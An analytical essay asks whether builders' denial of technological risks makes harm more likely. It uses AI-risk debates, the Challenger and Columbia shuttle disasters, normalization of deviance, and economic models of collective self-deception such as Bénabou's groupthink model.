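# Does denying a technology's risks make them more likely? Industry attitudes and safety outcomes

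## The claim and the ways it could be wrong

The people who build a technology usually know the most about how it can fail, and they usually have a lot to lose if others come to fear it. An old argument about industrial safety concludes from this that when builders dismiss a danger, it is less likely to get proper attention and so more likely to do harm. Versions of this argument appear in accident inquiries, in public health research on tobacco and chemicals, and lately in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI). "Builders" here means the people and firms that design, make or run a technology, including their managers.

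The claim that denying a technology's risks makes them more likely is about cause and effect. Establishing it requires evidence that a manager's confidence contributed to a later explosion, and that a worried manager in the same job would have prevented it. Examples of confident managers and later explosions are easy to find, but they don't show either of these things.

### From dismissal to harm

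The argument is that builders who dismiss a danger look for it less, make fewer safeguards against it, and resist outsiders who would require them.

Looking for risks comes first because the rest depends on it. Tests cost money, and a manager who is sure that a product is harmless has little reason to pay for one that could only embarrass the firm, so the firm never gathers the evidence that might have changed the manager's mind. Companies can also influence what other people look for by funding their research. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (2025) gives the example of the sugar industry, whose internal documents from 1959 to 1971 show that it funded research into a vaccine against tooth decay and into enzymes that break up dental plaque. Both projects drew attention away from the simpler idea of eating less sugar. This is decent evidence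 that funding influences what researchers look for, but weaker evidence about the effect of believing a product is safe, since a company might steer research this way precisely because it suspects that more direct research would find harm.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a relief valve, a warning label, an evacuation drill or a postponed launch. Someone has to approve the cost, and people are reluctant to spend money preventing something they do not expect. It is less clear how strongly belief affects action. According to *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, Sheeran and colleagues pooled experiments that raised people's sense of risk, and found small but statistically significant effects on intentions and behaviour. The effects were larger when the experiments also raised people's confidence that they could do something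 useful. In that paper's own study, though, perceived risk did not predict whether people intended to remove hazards from their homes.

Vaccination research has found similarly modest effects. The meta-analysis *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* found that risk messages raised perceived risk by about 0.16 standard deviations and intentions to vaccinate by about 0.14, though chance could explain the second increase. The two estimates are nearly equal, and both are best read as small and imprecise. All of these experiments studied individuals. The effect might be much larger in a firm, where one manager's belief can constrain the work of hundreds of engineers, or routine procedures might continue whatever the manager believes.

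The last step concerns outside checks, meaning regulators, courts, independent scientists, insurers or journalists who can force or prompt a safeguard. A builder who thinks a danger is imaginary will see a rule against it as only a burden, and may sincerely oppose it. Others oppose such rules less honestly. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 pieces of literature on corporate influence over science and identified eight corporate sectors that repeatedly engaged in it. The efforts of major industries, including tobacco, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, served to obscure harms and oppose regulation, among other things. Because the review gathers known instances of influence, it shows that the behaviour recurs across industries, but not how common it is among companies in general.

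### Denial, honest error and acknowledgement

Risk denial means builders saying or believing that a danger is absent or negligible when the evidence available to them does not justify it. A dismissal that the evidence did justify is not denial, even if it turns out to be wrong. *Don't Worry* discusses an article that reassured its readers about nuclear chain reactions two years before the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The commentary treats the article as an honest account of what people knew at the time. If that is right, the reassurance was a mistake but not denial.

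*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) instead draws on work on science denialism and defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus". An outsider can look up the consensus, but this standard works badly for new technologies, which may not have one. It works even worse where an industry has paid for most of the research and so helped shape the consensus. Judging builders by the evidence they had avoids both problems, but it requires reconstructing what they knew, and such reconstructions are usually disputed.

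Denial can also be sincere, when the speaker believes what he says, or strategic, when people publicly deny a risk they know or suspect is real. The difference affects which of the three steps we should expect to see. A sincere denier has no reason to look for the danger or guard against it. A strategic denier may study the danger closely in private, and may even protect the firm's own staff from it, while working to keep regulators away. New evidence might persuade a sincere denier, but someone who already has the evidence is more likely to respond to a subpoena.

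It can be hard to say whether an organisation's denial is sincere, because its members may believe different things. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the basic science of climate change while the company expressed doubt about it in publicity campaigns. People who sincerely deny a risk may also have seen the warning signs. They can see them repeatedly and come to regard them as normal, as happened in the Space Shuttle programme.

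Finally, acknowledgement means builders saying that a danger is real, whether or not they act on it. If acknowledgement included action, the claim that it leads to safeguards would be true by definition and nobody could test it.

"This will not cause a disaster" is also ambiguous, and people often misunderstand each other as a result. It can mean that the danger does not exist, or that it exists and people will deal with it. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) distinguishes predictions, which state what the speaker would bet on, from warnings, which state what will happen unless somebody acts. He thinks people often confuse the two. He also thinks forecasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avert a disaster, which he calls sleepwalk bias, and gives the Y2K computer bug as an example. An engineer who expects no disaster because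 she expects her colleagues to fix the fault is not denying the risk, but she would be if she told them they didn't need to fix it.

### Wanting the technology to succeed

People who want a technology to succeed can have good reason to want its dangers found early, though in arguments about new technologies any mention of danger is often taken as a sign of hostility. If engineers find a fault during design, they can fix it with a redesign, but if the public discovers it later, the industry can lose its customers or its licence to operate, or even collapse.

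The standard illustration is the airship Hindenburg, which burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Futurism's *Blast Radius* quotes Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who says the disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and fears a similar moment for AI. Aeroplanes were improving fast anyway, so the fire may get too much of the blame. But the general point holds even if airships had no great future, as long as their enthusiasts had a reason to care about the danger of hydrogen.

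This shows that enthusiasm for a technology is compatible with acknowledging its dangers, but not that the two go together in practice. Finding a danger early benefits the whole industry over many years, while whoever announces it suffers immediately. A company that publishes a fault may lose sales to a rival that has the same fault but keeps quiet about it. A manager who expects to change jobs before the danger matters has even less to gain from disclosing it. Enthusiasts should therefore acknowledge dangers more readily where something makes the industry share the losses from disclosure, or where a single accident would plainly hurt every firm.

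### Dismissal as evidence and as cause

When the people who know a technology best say it is safe, that is some reason to believe them. But if they are wrong, saying so may increase the danger. These two points are compatible, though people regularly use one to rebut the other.

An early exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, contains both points. From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel published a series of interviews about AI and its possible dangers (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). In one round, three researchers estimated the chance that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. One put it below 1%, another at 0.1%, and the third at zero, calling the idea ludicrous.

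A reader found this depressing. A commenter asked why, since experts who expect things to go well are a reason to think humanity's chances are better. But the commenter added that people who deny a threat are less likely to do what would prevent it, so if these researchers were the ones who mattered, their confidence was itself a danger. The commenter doubted that they did matter, because expertise in specialised AI programs has little bearing on machines with general intelligence. Kruel answered that he had chosen people for their influence, since they had students and colleagues who might listen to them.

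The value of a dismissal as evidence depends on how well the speaker understands the danger, while the harm it can cause depends on how much the speaker controls the safeguards or influences those who do. A retired specialist with no budget can provide good evidence and have almost no effect on safety. A chief executive who has never read the safety reports provides hardly any evidence but can do a great deal of damage.

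An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose critics raise 1,000 alarms about new technologies, and 300 of the dangers are real. A real danger does harm 80% of the time if experts dismiss it and 30% of the time if they acknowledge it, because acknowledging it leads to safeguards. The other 700 do no harm, and experts dismiss 90% of them. The remaining variable is how often experts dismiss the real dangers.

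If experts dismiss half of the real dangers, they dismiss 150 real dangers and 630 unreal ones, and 120 of those 780 end in harm, or about 15%. They accept 150 real dangers and 70 unreal ones, and 45 of those 220 end in harm, or about 20%. A dismissed danger is then slightly less likely to end in harm than an accepted one. If experts instead dismiss 80% of the real dangers, they dismiss 240 real dangers and 630 unreal ones, and 192 of those 870 end in harm, or about 22%. They accept 60 real dangers and 70 unreal ones, and 18 of those 130 end in harm, or about 14%. In this case, a dismissed danger is more likely to end in harm than an accepted one.

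| | Experts dismiss 50% of real dangers | Experts dismiss 80% of real dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the danger is real, after dismissal | 19% | 28% |
| Chance the danger is real, after acceptance | 68% | 46% |
| Chance of harm before the experts speak | 16.5% | 21% |
| Chance of harm after dismissal | 15% | 22% |
| Chance of harm after acceptance | 20% | 14% |

With these numbers, a dismissal starts to raise the chance of harm when experts dismiss about 63% of real dangers. In both columns, it still lowers the chance that the danger is real below the initial 30%. Whether a dismissal is good news therefore depends on how well experts tell real dangers from false ones.

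Even when experts' dismissal of a danger is a good sign, persuading them to take the danger seriously can reduce harm. In the first column, if the experts took all 780 dismissed dangers seriously, harm would follow in 45 of them instead of 120. That would also mean taking precautions against 630 dangers that do not exist. The example leaves out this burden, which builders tend to bring up, with some justification.

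Another participant in the LessWrong exchange objected that the commenter was breaking a rule of probability. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the rule that the average of one's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal one's present belief. Nobody can consistently become gloomier both on hearing "we are doomed" and on hearing "all is well". The commenter replied that only the reassurance was cause for gloom, and that more acknowledgement of risk would have been encouraging. This is consistent and matches the second column, where the 21% rises to 22% after dismissal and falls to 14% after acceptance.

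*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011), a paper in the philosophy of science, calls a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event, and weakly self-frustrating if spreading it lowers that probability. A builder's assurance that a technology will cause no harm is weakly self-frustrating whenever it leads people to drop safeguards.

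Kopec is mainly interested in how such predictions affect the evidence that follows. He imagines an election with three voters, in which an analyst thinks voter A supports candidate X and therefore predicts that X will beat Y. If the voters never hear the prediction and the other two vote at random, X is three times as likely to win if the analyst is right about A as if she is wrong. If she announces the prediction and it wins over voter B, X is only twice as likely to win. In his other variants, the announcement raises the ratio to four or lowers it to three quarters, and in the latter case the predicted result counts against the theory behind it. Similarly, when an alarm leads to safeguards and nothing then goes wrong, observers learn little from the outcome about whether the alarm was justified.

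*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving two conditional predictions, the chance of disaster if nobody responds and the chance if people respond in some stated way. Asking builders for both numbers would also expose the ambiguity Schubert noticed, because a builder who expects others to fix the problem would have to give a high number for the first and a low number for the second.

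### Rival hypotheses

In the example above, the claim that denial causes harm depends on the gap between 80% and 30%. Each rival claim implies something different about those two figures.

Perhaps outside checks decide the outcome whatever builders believe. A firm under a strict regulator installs a safeguard even if its managers think it's silly, while an unregulated firm with tight margins leaves it out however worried its managers are. The two figures would then be equal, and dismissal could only be good news. The best test would be a case where builders' attitudes changed while the rules stayed the same, or the reverse. This hypothesis looks strongest where outsiders can see the danger. Schubert suggests that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a catastrophe when it arrives too fast or is hard to observe. When a danger is hard to observe, regulators also have to rely on what builders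 tell them, so denial might do harm mainly by preventing outside checks from working.

Acknowledging a danger may also change nothing if builders don't act on it. They may admit the danger, hold a conference on it and carry on as before. Some critics think that acknowledgement can even do harm. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that in September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated AI executives' language about existential risk and moments later praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States. It adds that months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the executives' warnings caused the weaker law. Testing the hypothesis requires looking past statements to sacrifices by builders,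 such as spending money on testing, accepting delays, or making commitments that somebody else can enforce.

The third possibility is that concern itself draws people into building. Someone who believes that a technology is both dangerous and inevitable may conclude that it would be safer, or at least more interesting, to take part. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites Elon Musk, who warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later founded an AI company. In June 2025 he explained that it was going to happen with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. If many people reason this way, acknowledging the risks adds builders and perhaps speeds up development. The harm that follows acceptance could then rise well above 30%, even if all the newcomers are sincere and more careful than the average builder.

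These could all be true at once, along with the original claim. Denial might matter a great deal in an industry with weak regulators and hardly at all in one with strong regulators.

### Why famous disasters are a poor sample

Most of what people know about risk denial comes from disasters, after which investigators collect statements and documents and publish what managers said beforehand. Nobody investigates a plant that had no accident, so there is no record of managers who dismissed a danger and were right, or of engineers whose precautions worked.

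In the invented example, when experts dismiss half of the real dangers, the 1,000 alarms lead to 165 disasters, 120 of which (73%) experts had dismissed beforehand. A historian who studied only the disasters would find denial in most of them, which could be very misleading. Experts dismissed 78% of all the alarms, so dismissal was slightly less common before disasters than in general. Its effect becomes clear when the disasters are compared with the real dangers that did no harm. Experts had dismissed only 30 of those 135, or 22%.

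That comparison group is hard to assemble. One reader of Schubert's essay suggested checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but admitted this would be difficult. Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, accepts that courts have reason to fear hindsight bias but argues against ignoring outcomes altogether, since a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. The sign is weaker the more often good decisions also end badly. Cases where builders took a danger seriously and little went wrong are therefore especially useful for testing the claim about denial, provided there is independent reason to think the danger was real.

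## The Space Shuttle and how sincere denial takes hold

The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger is more useful evidence than most famous disasters. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, had put a number on the risk beforehand, and anyone can check it against all 135 Shuttle flights, including the successful ones. The official inquiry also published memos in which engineers and managers argued about the faulty part, some written more than eight years before the accident. Famous disasters are still a poor sample, however, and everyone who studies Challenger already knows how it ended.

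### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, to find out why. *The Cause of the Accident*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, locates the failure in a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals let hot gas through.

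Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap at each joint. The designers packed the joint with putty to keep hot gas off the rubber. They expected the rising pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

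The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* describes a 1977 test in which engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the sides of the joint to bend towards each other and squeeze the rings. Instead the sides bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, which would loosen the rings just after ignition. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause much trouble and scheduled no further tests to settle the question.

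Engineers at Marshall disagreed. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted a January 1978 memo for his branch chief, John Miller, warning that hot gas could leak and cause a "catastrophic failure". Nobody answered, so a year later Ray drafted a blunter memo. The Commission could find no reply to that one either. In February 1979 he took the test results to two makers of O-rings. Staff at one told him that the gap was larger than any they had experience with and that NASA should consider a different type of seal, but the design stayed as it was.

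Some builders acknowledged the danger from the start, but they could not order a redesign, and the people who could were not worried enough to do it. Even a manager who privately shared Ray's fears would have had to find the money to act on them. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 because its bid was the cheapest, although the evaluators had ranked it last of four bidders on design and development.

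### How damage became acceptable

In November 1980 NASA gave the joint a safety rating of 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the Shuttle but that a backup existed. In the same entry, NASA's staff wrote that they did not know whether the backup, a second ring, would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure.

After the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one of the boosters' primary O-rings by 0.053 inches. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings at all, but managers did not report the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work and removed the R, for redundant, from the joint's 1R rating. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so in March 1983 officials signed a waiver and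 the Shuttle kept flying. Michael Weeks, who approved the waiver at headquarters, told the Commission that people thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

Some of those involved continued to believe that the joint had a working backup seal. Glynn Lunney, a senior programme manager who approved the waiver, said he had assumed there would be two working seals most of the time. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one seal, told investigators he had thought the joint already qualified for its R (redundant) rating. Staff at both organisations still used the old rating in some records long after the change.

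After the tenth flight returned in February 1984 with two more damaged rings, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. Because of that margin, Marshall's staff recorded that the damage was no reason to delay future launches, and NASA's top-level review cleared the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, wrote to Marshall that the Titan rocket, the model for Thiokol's design, had flown over a thousand such joints without a failure, but that he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

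Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, criticized this reasoning in his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had noted that the erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because engineers design beams not to crack at all. He also examined the formula used to predict the depth of erosion. It came from a curve fitted to scattered data, and some data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising.

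The test used to check the seals may have made the damage worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and NASA raised the test pressure for the tenth flight. Miller at Marshall and Brian Russell at Thiokol both concluded that the air was blowing holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. The Commission's table of flights fits their conclusion. Inspectors found erosion or escaping gas on one of the eight earlier flights whose boosters they could examine, and on 11 of the 15 flights from the tenth until Challenger.

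### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected Challenger's launch to be unusually cold. Thiokol at first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest previous launch. On that launch, gas had blown soot past the first O-ring in a joint and heated the second. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster, but the company's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's advice while its engineers kept objecting. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that NASA had in effect asked them to prove the launch unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove it safe.

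The record of damage on earlier flights would not have settled the argument. Inspectors had found erosion or escaping gas on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, and on 8 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, chance would produce a pattern that strong about 6% of the time. But all four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test. Among flights after that change, all four cold ones and 7 of the 11 warmer ones had damage, a pattern that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The engineers did have a good physical reason to expect cold rubber to seal badly, and no earlier flight had joints within 20 degrees of Challenger's 31°F. Thiokol had found no damage in ground tests of motors with joints as cold as 40°F, but that was still nine degrees warmer. The evidence did not prove that the launch would fail, but it gave nobody grounds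 for confidence that it would succeed, so calling it safe was risk denial.

The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* adds that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's written advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. This is close to the evidence needed to show that denial makes accidents more likely, because it suggests that better-informed people in the same jobs would have acted differently. But the Commission made this judgement after the disaster, and waiting for a warmer day would not have fixed the faulty joint.

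### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Experience with other rockets did not support the managers. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could achieve 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no people, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that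 it was close to 1 or that it should be.

Some engineers also gave low estimates of the risk. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of those engines alone failing at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

The Shuttle's history allows a rough test of these numbers. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If every flight carried the same independent risk, the chances are as follows.

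| Risk of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |

The shuttle's two losses are easily consistent with the engineers' figure but far out of line with the managers'. They are too few to narrow the estimate much further, since they are compatible with any constant risk per flight between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 20.

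The risk changed over the course of the programme. In 2011, as it was ending, NASA's safety analysts used what they had learned since the early flights to estimate that the risk had been about 1 in 9 for the first flights and about 1 in 10 around the time of Challenger, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If so, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were also much too optimistic at the time. NASA would have been lucky to complete the first 24 flights without a loss, because at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight the chance of doing so is only about 8%.

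### Whether the managers believed it

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number. They may have wanted to assure the government that NASA was nearly perfect, to protect its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. In June 1986 he told the press that NASA had either misled Congress and the public on purpose or lacked common sense, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*.

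There is evidence of both strategic and sincere denial. The Commission found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA minimised them in briefings and reports. This looks strategic, at least on the part of whoever prepared the briefings. But some officials still believed in the backup seal after approving documents that said they could not rely on it. They said so after the accident, when it made them look confused, and a strategic denier would probably have prepared a better explanation. NASA also put Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, on board Challenger with the whole country watching. Managers who privately expected to lose one flight in 100 would have been taking an extraordinary gamble with their own programme. Sincere denial seems the better explanation for most of them, though probably not for all.

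Sincere denial was not universal at NASA. Feynman praised the agency's checks on the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and staff treated any error found in testing as very serious and traced its origin. They had found only about six such errors in all. Since the programmers faced the same pressure to launch as the rest of NASA, their example suggests that procedure can protect people from fooling themselves, whatever their managers believe. Even so, Feynman noted that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

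### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of how sincere people reached this point is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded from the records that they had mostly followed the rules, and that this was how the trouble arose. She called the process normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

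Each round of the process looked reasonable to the people in it. Inspectors found damage the design did not allow for. Engineers studied it, found an explanation and a safety margin, and recommended flying, and the review boards formally accepted the risk. The next time similar damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. On Vaughan's account, this happened to engineers as well as managers, since Thiokol's engineers also recommended flight after flight before objecting the night before Challenger's launch.

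Feynman found the same drift in the main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civilian aircraft, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA first followed a similar rule, but when cracks kept appearing, its staff argued that only a completely broken blade should count. No engine had ever failed by that definition.

Vaughan's account may be too kind to the managers. Ray and Miller never accepted the joint as normal, so people at Marshall had a written dissent from 1978. Feynman put more weight on the schedule than Vaughan did. He thought engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria on time, so people found logical-sounding reasons to alter the criteria. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because a manager under pressure has a motive to find each small step reasonable.

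After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the joint never caused another loss in the remaining 110 flights. But on the 113th flight, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The Shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The investigation board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which pictures existed, although NASA's design rules did not allow debris to hit the Shuttle. Managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them. The board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern of Challenger by relying on past success instead of engineering analysis.

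By then everyone at NASA knew that a Shuttle could be lost, since they had all seen it happen. Managers acknowledged the danger in general but still dismissed this particular form of it.

### Workers who talk themselves into feeling safe

Vaughan explains how a group can gradually come to treat a warning sign as acceptable without anyone wanting to. Some economists have asked whether people also benefit from not seeing a danger. George Akerlof and William Dickens, in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), modeled workers in a hazardous industry. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I took a job that may kill me".

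They assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and keep a belief once they have adopted it. In their example, a worker takes a dangerous job for the higher pay. No safety equipment exists yet, so fear does him no good, and he comes to believe that the job is safe. When equipment well worth its price is later invented, he doesn't buy it because he thinks he doesn't need it.

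Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety equipment costs a worker $600 a year and prevents an accident that has a 1% yearly chance of costing him $100,000. His expected loss without it is $1,000 a year, so he should buy it. If he has convinced himself that the chance is 0.1%, he expects to lose only $100 a year and doesn't buy it. He might choose to hold that belief even if he foresaw this result, provided the years without fear were worth more to him than the $400 a year he later loses on average by not buying the equipment. Akerlof and Dickens conclude that a law requiring the equipment can leave everyone better off.

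*Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), published by the free-market foundation FEE, objects that legislators and officials suffer from dissonance too, and that politicians can exploit voters' discomfort. This is a fair objection to the policy, but it does not dispute the account of the workers. If anything, it extends that account to regulators, who may also prefer to think that the industry they approved is safe.

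### How denial spreads between colleagues

The worker in that model deceives himself alone. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) examines what happens when people who can ignore bad news depend on each other. Its epigraph is the Columbia board's finding that NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking undermined effective decision-making".

In his model, several people work on a joint project, and each decides whether to press on or hold back. Person i eventually receives

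U_i = θ[αe_i + (1 − α)e_−i]

where e_i is 1 if that person presses on and 0 if not, and e_−i is the average of the others' choices. The share of the result that depends on a person's own choice is α, so 1 − α measures how far each person's fate is in the hands of colleagues. The value of the project is θ. It equals θ_H after good news and a lower number, θ_L, after bad news. Pressing on also costs each person an amount c.

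People in the model also enjoy looking forward to a good result and suffer from dreading a bad one, and s is the weight they give these feelings relative to the result itself. Everyone receives the same news. When it is bad, a person can stay hopeful by playing it down or forgetting it, but then presses on when it would be better to stop.

In an example of how one person's choice affects another's, two managers share a project equally, so α is ½. The project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad, continuing costs 1, and feelings count half as much as results. The managers receive bad news, and for simplicity, a manager who ignores it forgets it completely.

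Suppose first that her colleague faces the news and stops. If she stops too, she ends with 0. If she ignores the news, she loses 1, loses another 5 through her own share of the project, and gains 5 from hope, which is half of the 10 she expects. Her total is −1, so she does better by facing the news.

Now suppose her colleague ignores the news and presses on. If she faces it, she has a loss of 5 that she cannot prevent, plus 2.5 points of dread, for a total of −7.5. If she ignores it, she loses 1 point plus the full 10 but still has her 5 points of hope. That totals −6, so she now does better to ignore the news.

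| Her total | Colleague faces the news | Colleague ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the news | 0 | −7.5 |
| She ignores the news | −1 | −6 |

Each would get 0 if both faced the facts. But once both are in denial, neither gains by facing them alone.

When θ_L is below zero, pressing on after bad news does more harm than good, and one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others. If a colleague's denial will hurt someone, the truth becomes more painful to her and she has more reason to avoid it. If θ_L is positive, her colleague's misplaced optimism helps her, so the truth is easier to bear and she has less reason to avoid it. With θ_L at +1 in the example, her gain from ignoring the news falls slightly when her colleague ignores it, from 4.5 to 4.25. Bénabou calls the useful kind of shared optimism "group morale". It can help a new venture get started, then become dangerous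 when the same people run something that can fail catastrophically.

People who know that they tend to forget bad news will be less cheered by their own optimism. For them, Bénabou derives a second condition. A group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some strengths of feeling, only if

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the chance that the news is good. The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues' denial does to each person, and it has to be large enough. If good news comes 90% of the time in the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 5. Shared denial then gives each manager −7, which is still a little better than −7.5 for facing the facts alone.

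Denial passes down from leaders because workers usually depend more on their leaders' decisions than leaders depend on theirs. If a manager presses on with a doomed project, her staff may lose their jobs, so her denial gives them a strong reason to ignore the project's problems. An engineer's private optimism does the manager little harm, so it hardly affects what she wants to believe. For some values of the model's parameters, the manager's attitude depends only on her own circumstances, and the workers copy it, whether it is realism or denial.

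Bénabou's model fits the Shuttle only in part. The Shuttle was a complex new technology with large rewards and a small chance of disaster, run by people whose careers depended on it, and Bénabou expects shared denial in such projects. But the managers' beliefs did not pass down to their engineers, whose estimates of the risk were up to a thousand times higher. The model also assumes that everyone sees the same news, while the officials who approved Challenger's launch had not heard about the O-rings. It seems to fit the project managers at Marshall and Thiokol better, because they did see the evidence and each had reason to hope that the others were right.

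Bénabou also explains why such groups treat dissenters badly. Once people have committed to a project, a colleague who reminds them of the bad news only makes them miserable, and they may refuse to listen or even punish her. They would have been wise to protect dissenters before there was any bad news. NASA's software testers had something like this protection, because finding faults was their job.

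### Whether people can choose their beliefs

Both models assume that people have some control over what they believe. This is the easiest assumption to doubt, since nobody can decide to believe that a cracked beam is whole. Bénabou answers that the choice need not be conscious, and can consist of how much attention people pay to news and how they interpret it. He also cites experiments in which people were repeatedly told how they ranked in intelligence. They adjusted their opinions of themselves too little after bad news, and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that the news contained no information about the person.

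Evidence from working life is harder to interpret. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble, which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling customers. But they may have believed it because the colleagues and figures they dealt with all day supported it, rather than because it was comforting.

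In a variant of Bénabou's model, people avoid learning whether the news is bad because they prefer to find out later, in the familiar way that someone puts off a medical test. This requires no self-deception, and it also spreads when it increases the risks that others bear. Thiokol's decision in 1977 not to schedule tests of the joint's movement could be an example, although the company may just have thought the tests were a waste of money.

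The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who has studied dangerous jobs since the 1970s, provides the main evidence against Akerlof and Dickens. His *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours of work, 24% of workers called their jobs dangerous. In industries with forty or more, such as logging and meat products, all workers did. His *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* adds that workers at four chemical plants estimated their accident risk, on average, at about the published rate. These results would be hard to explain if workers in dangerous jobs commonly persuaded themselves that the jobs were safe.

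Workers also seem to become more aware of danger over time, whereas in the model they become less aware. In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, Viscusi and O'Conner (1984) summarise earlier findings that people take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn from experience, and quit if the experience is bad enough given the pay. By Viscusi's figures, more than a third of workers who quit manufacturing jobs do so because they find that the hazards are greater than they had thought.

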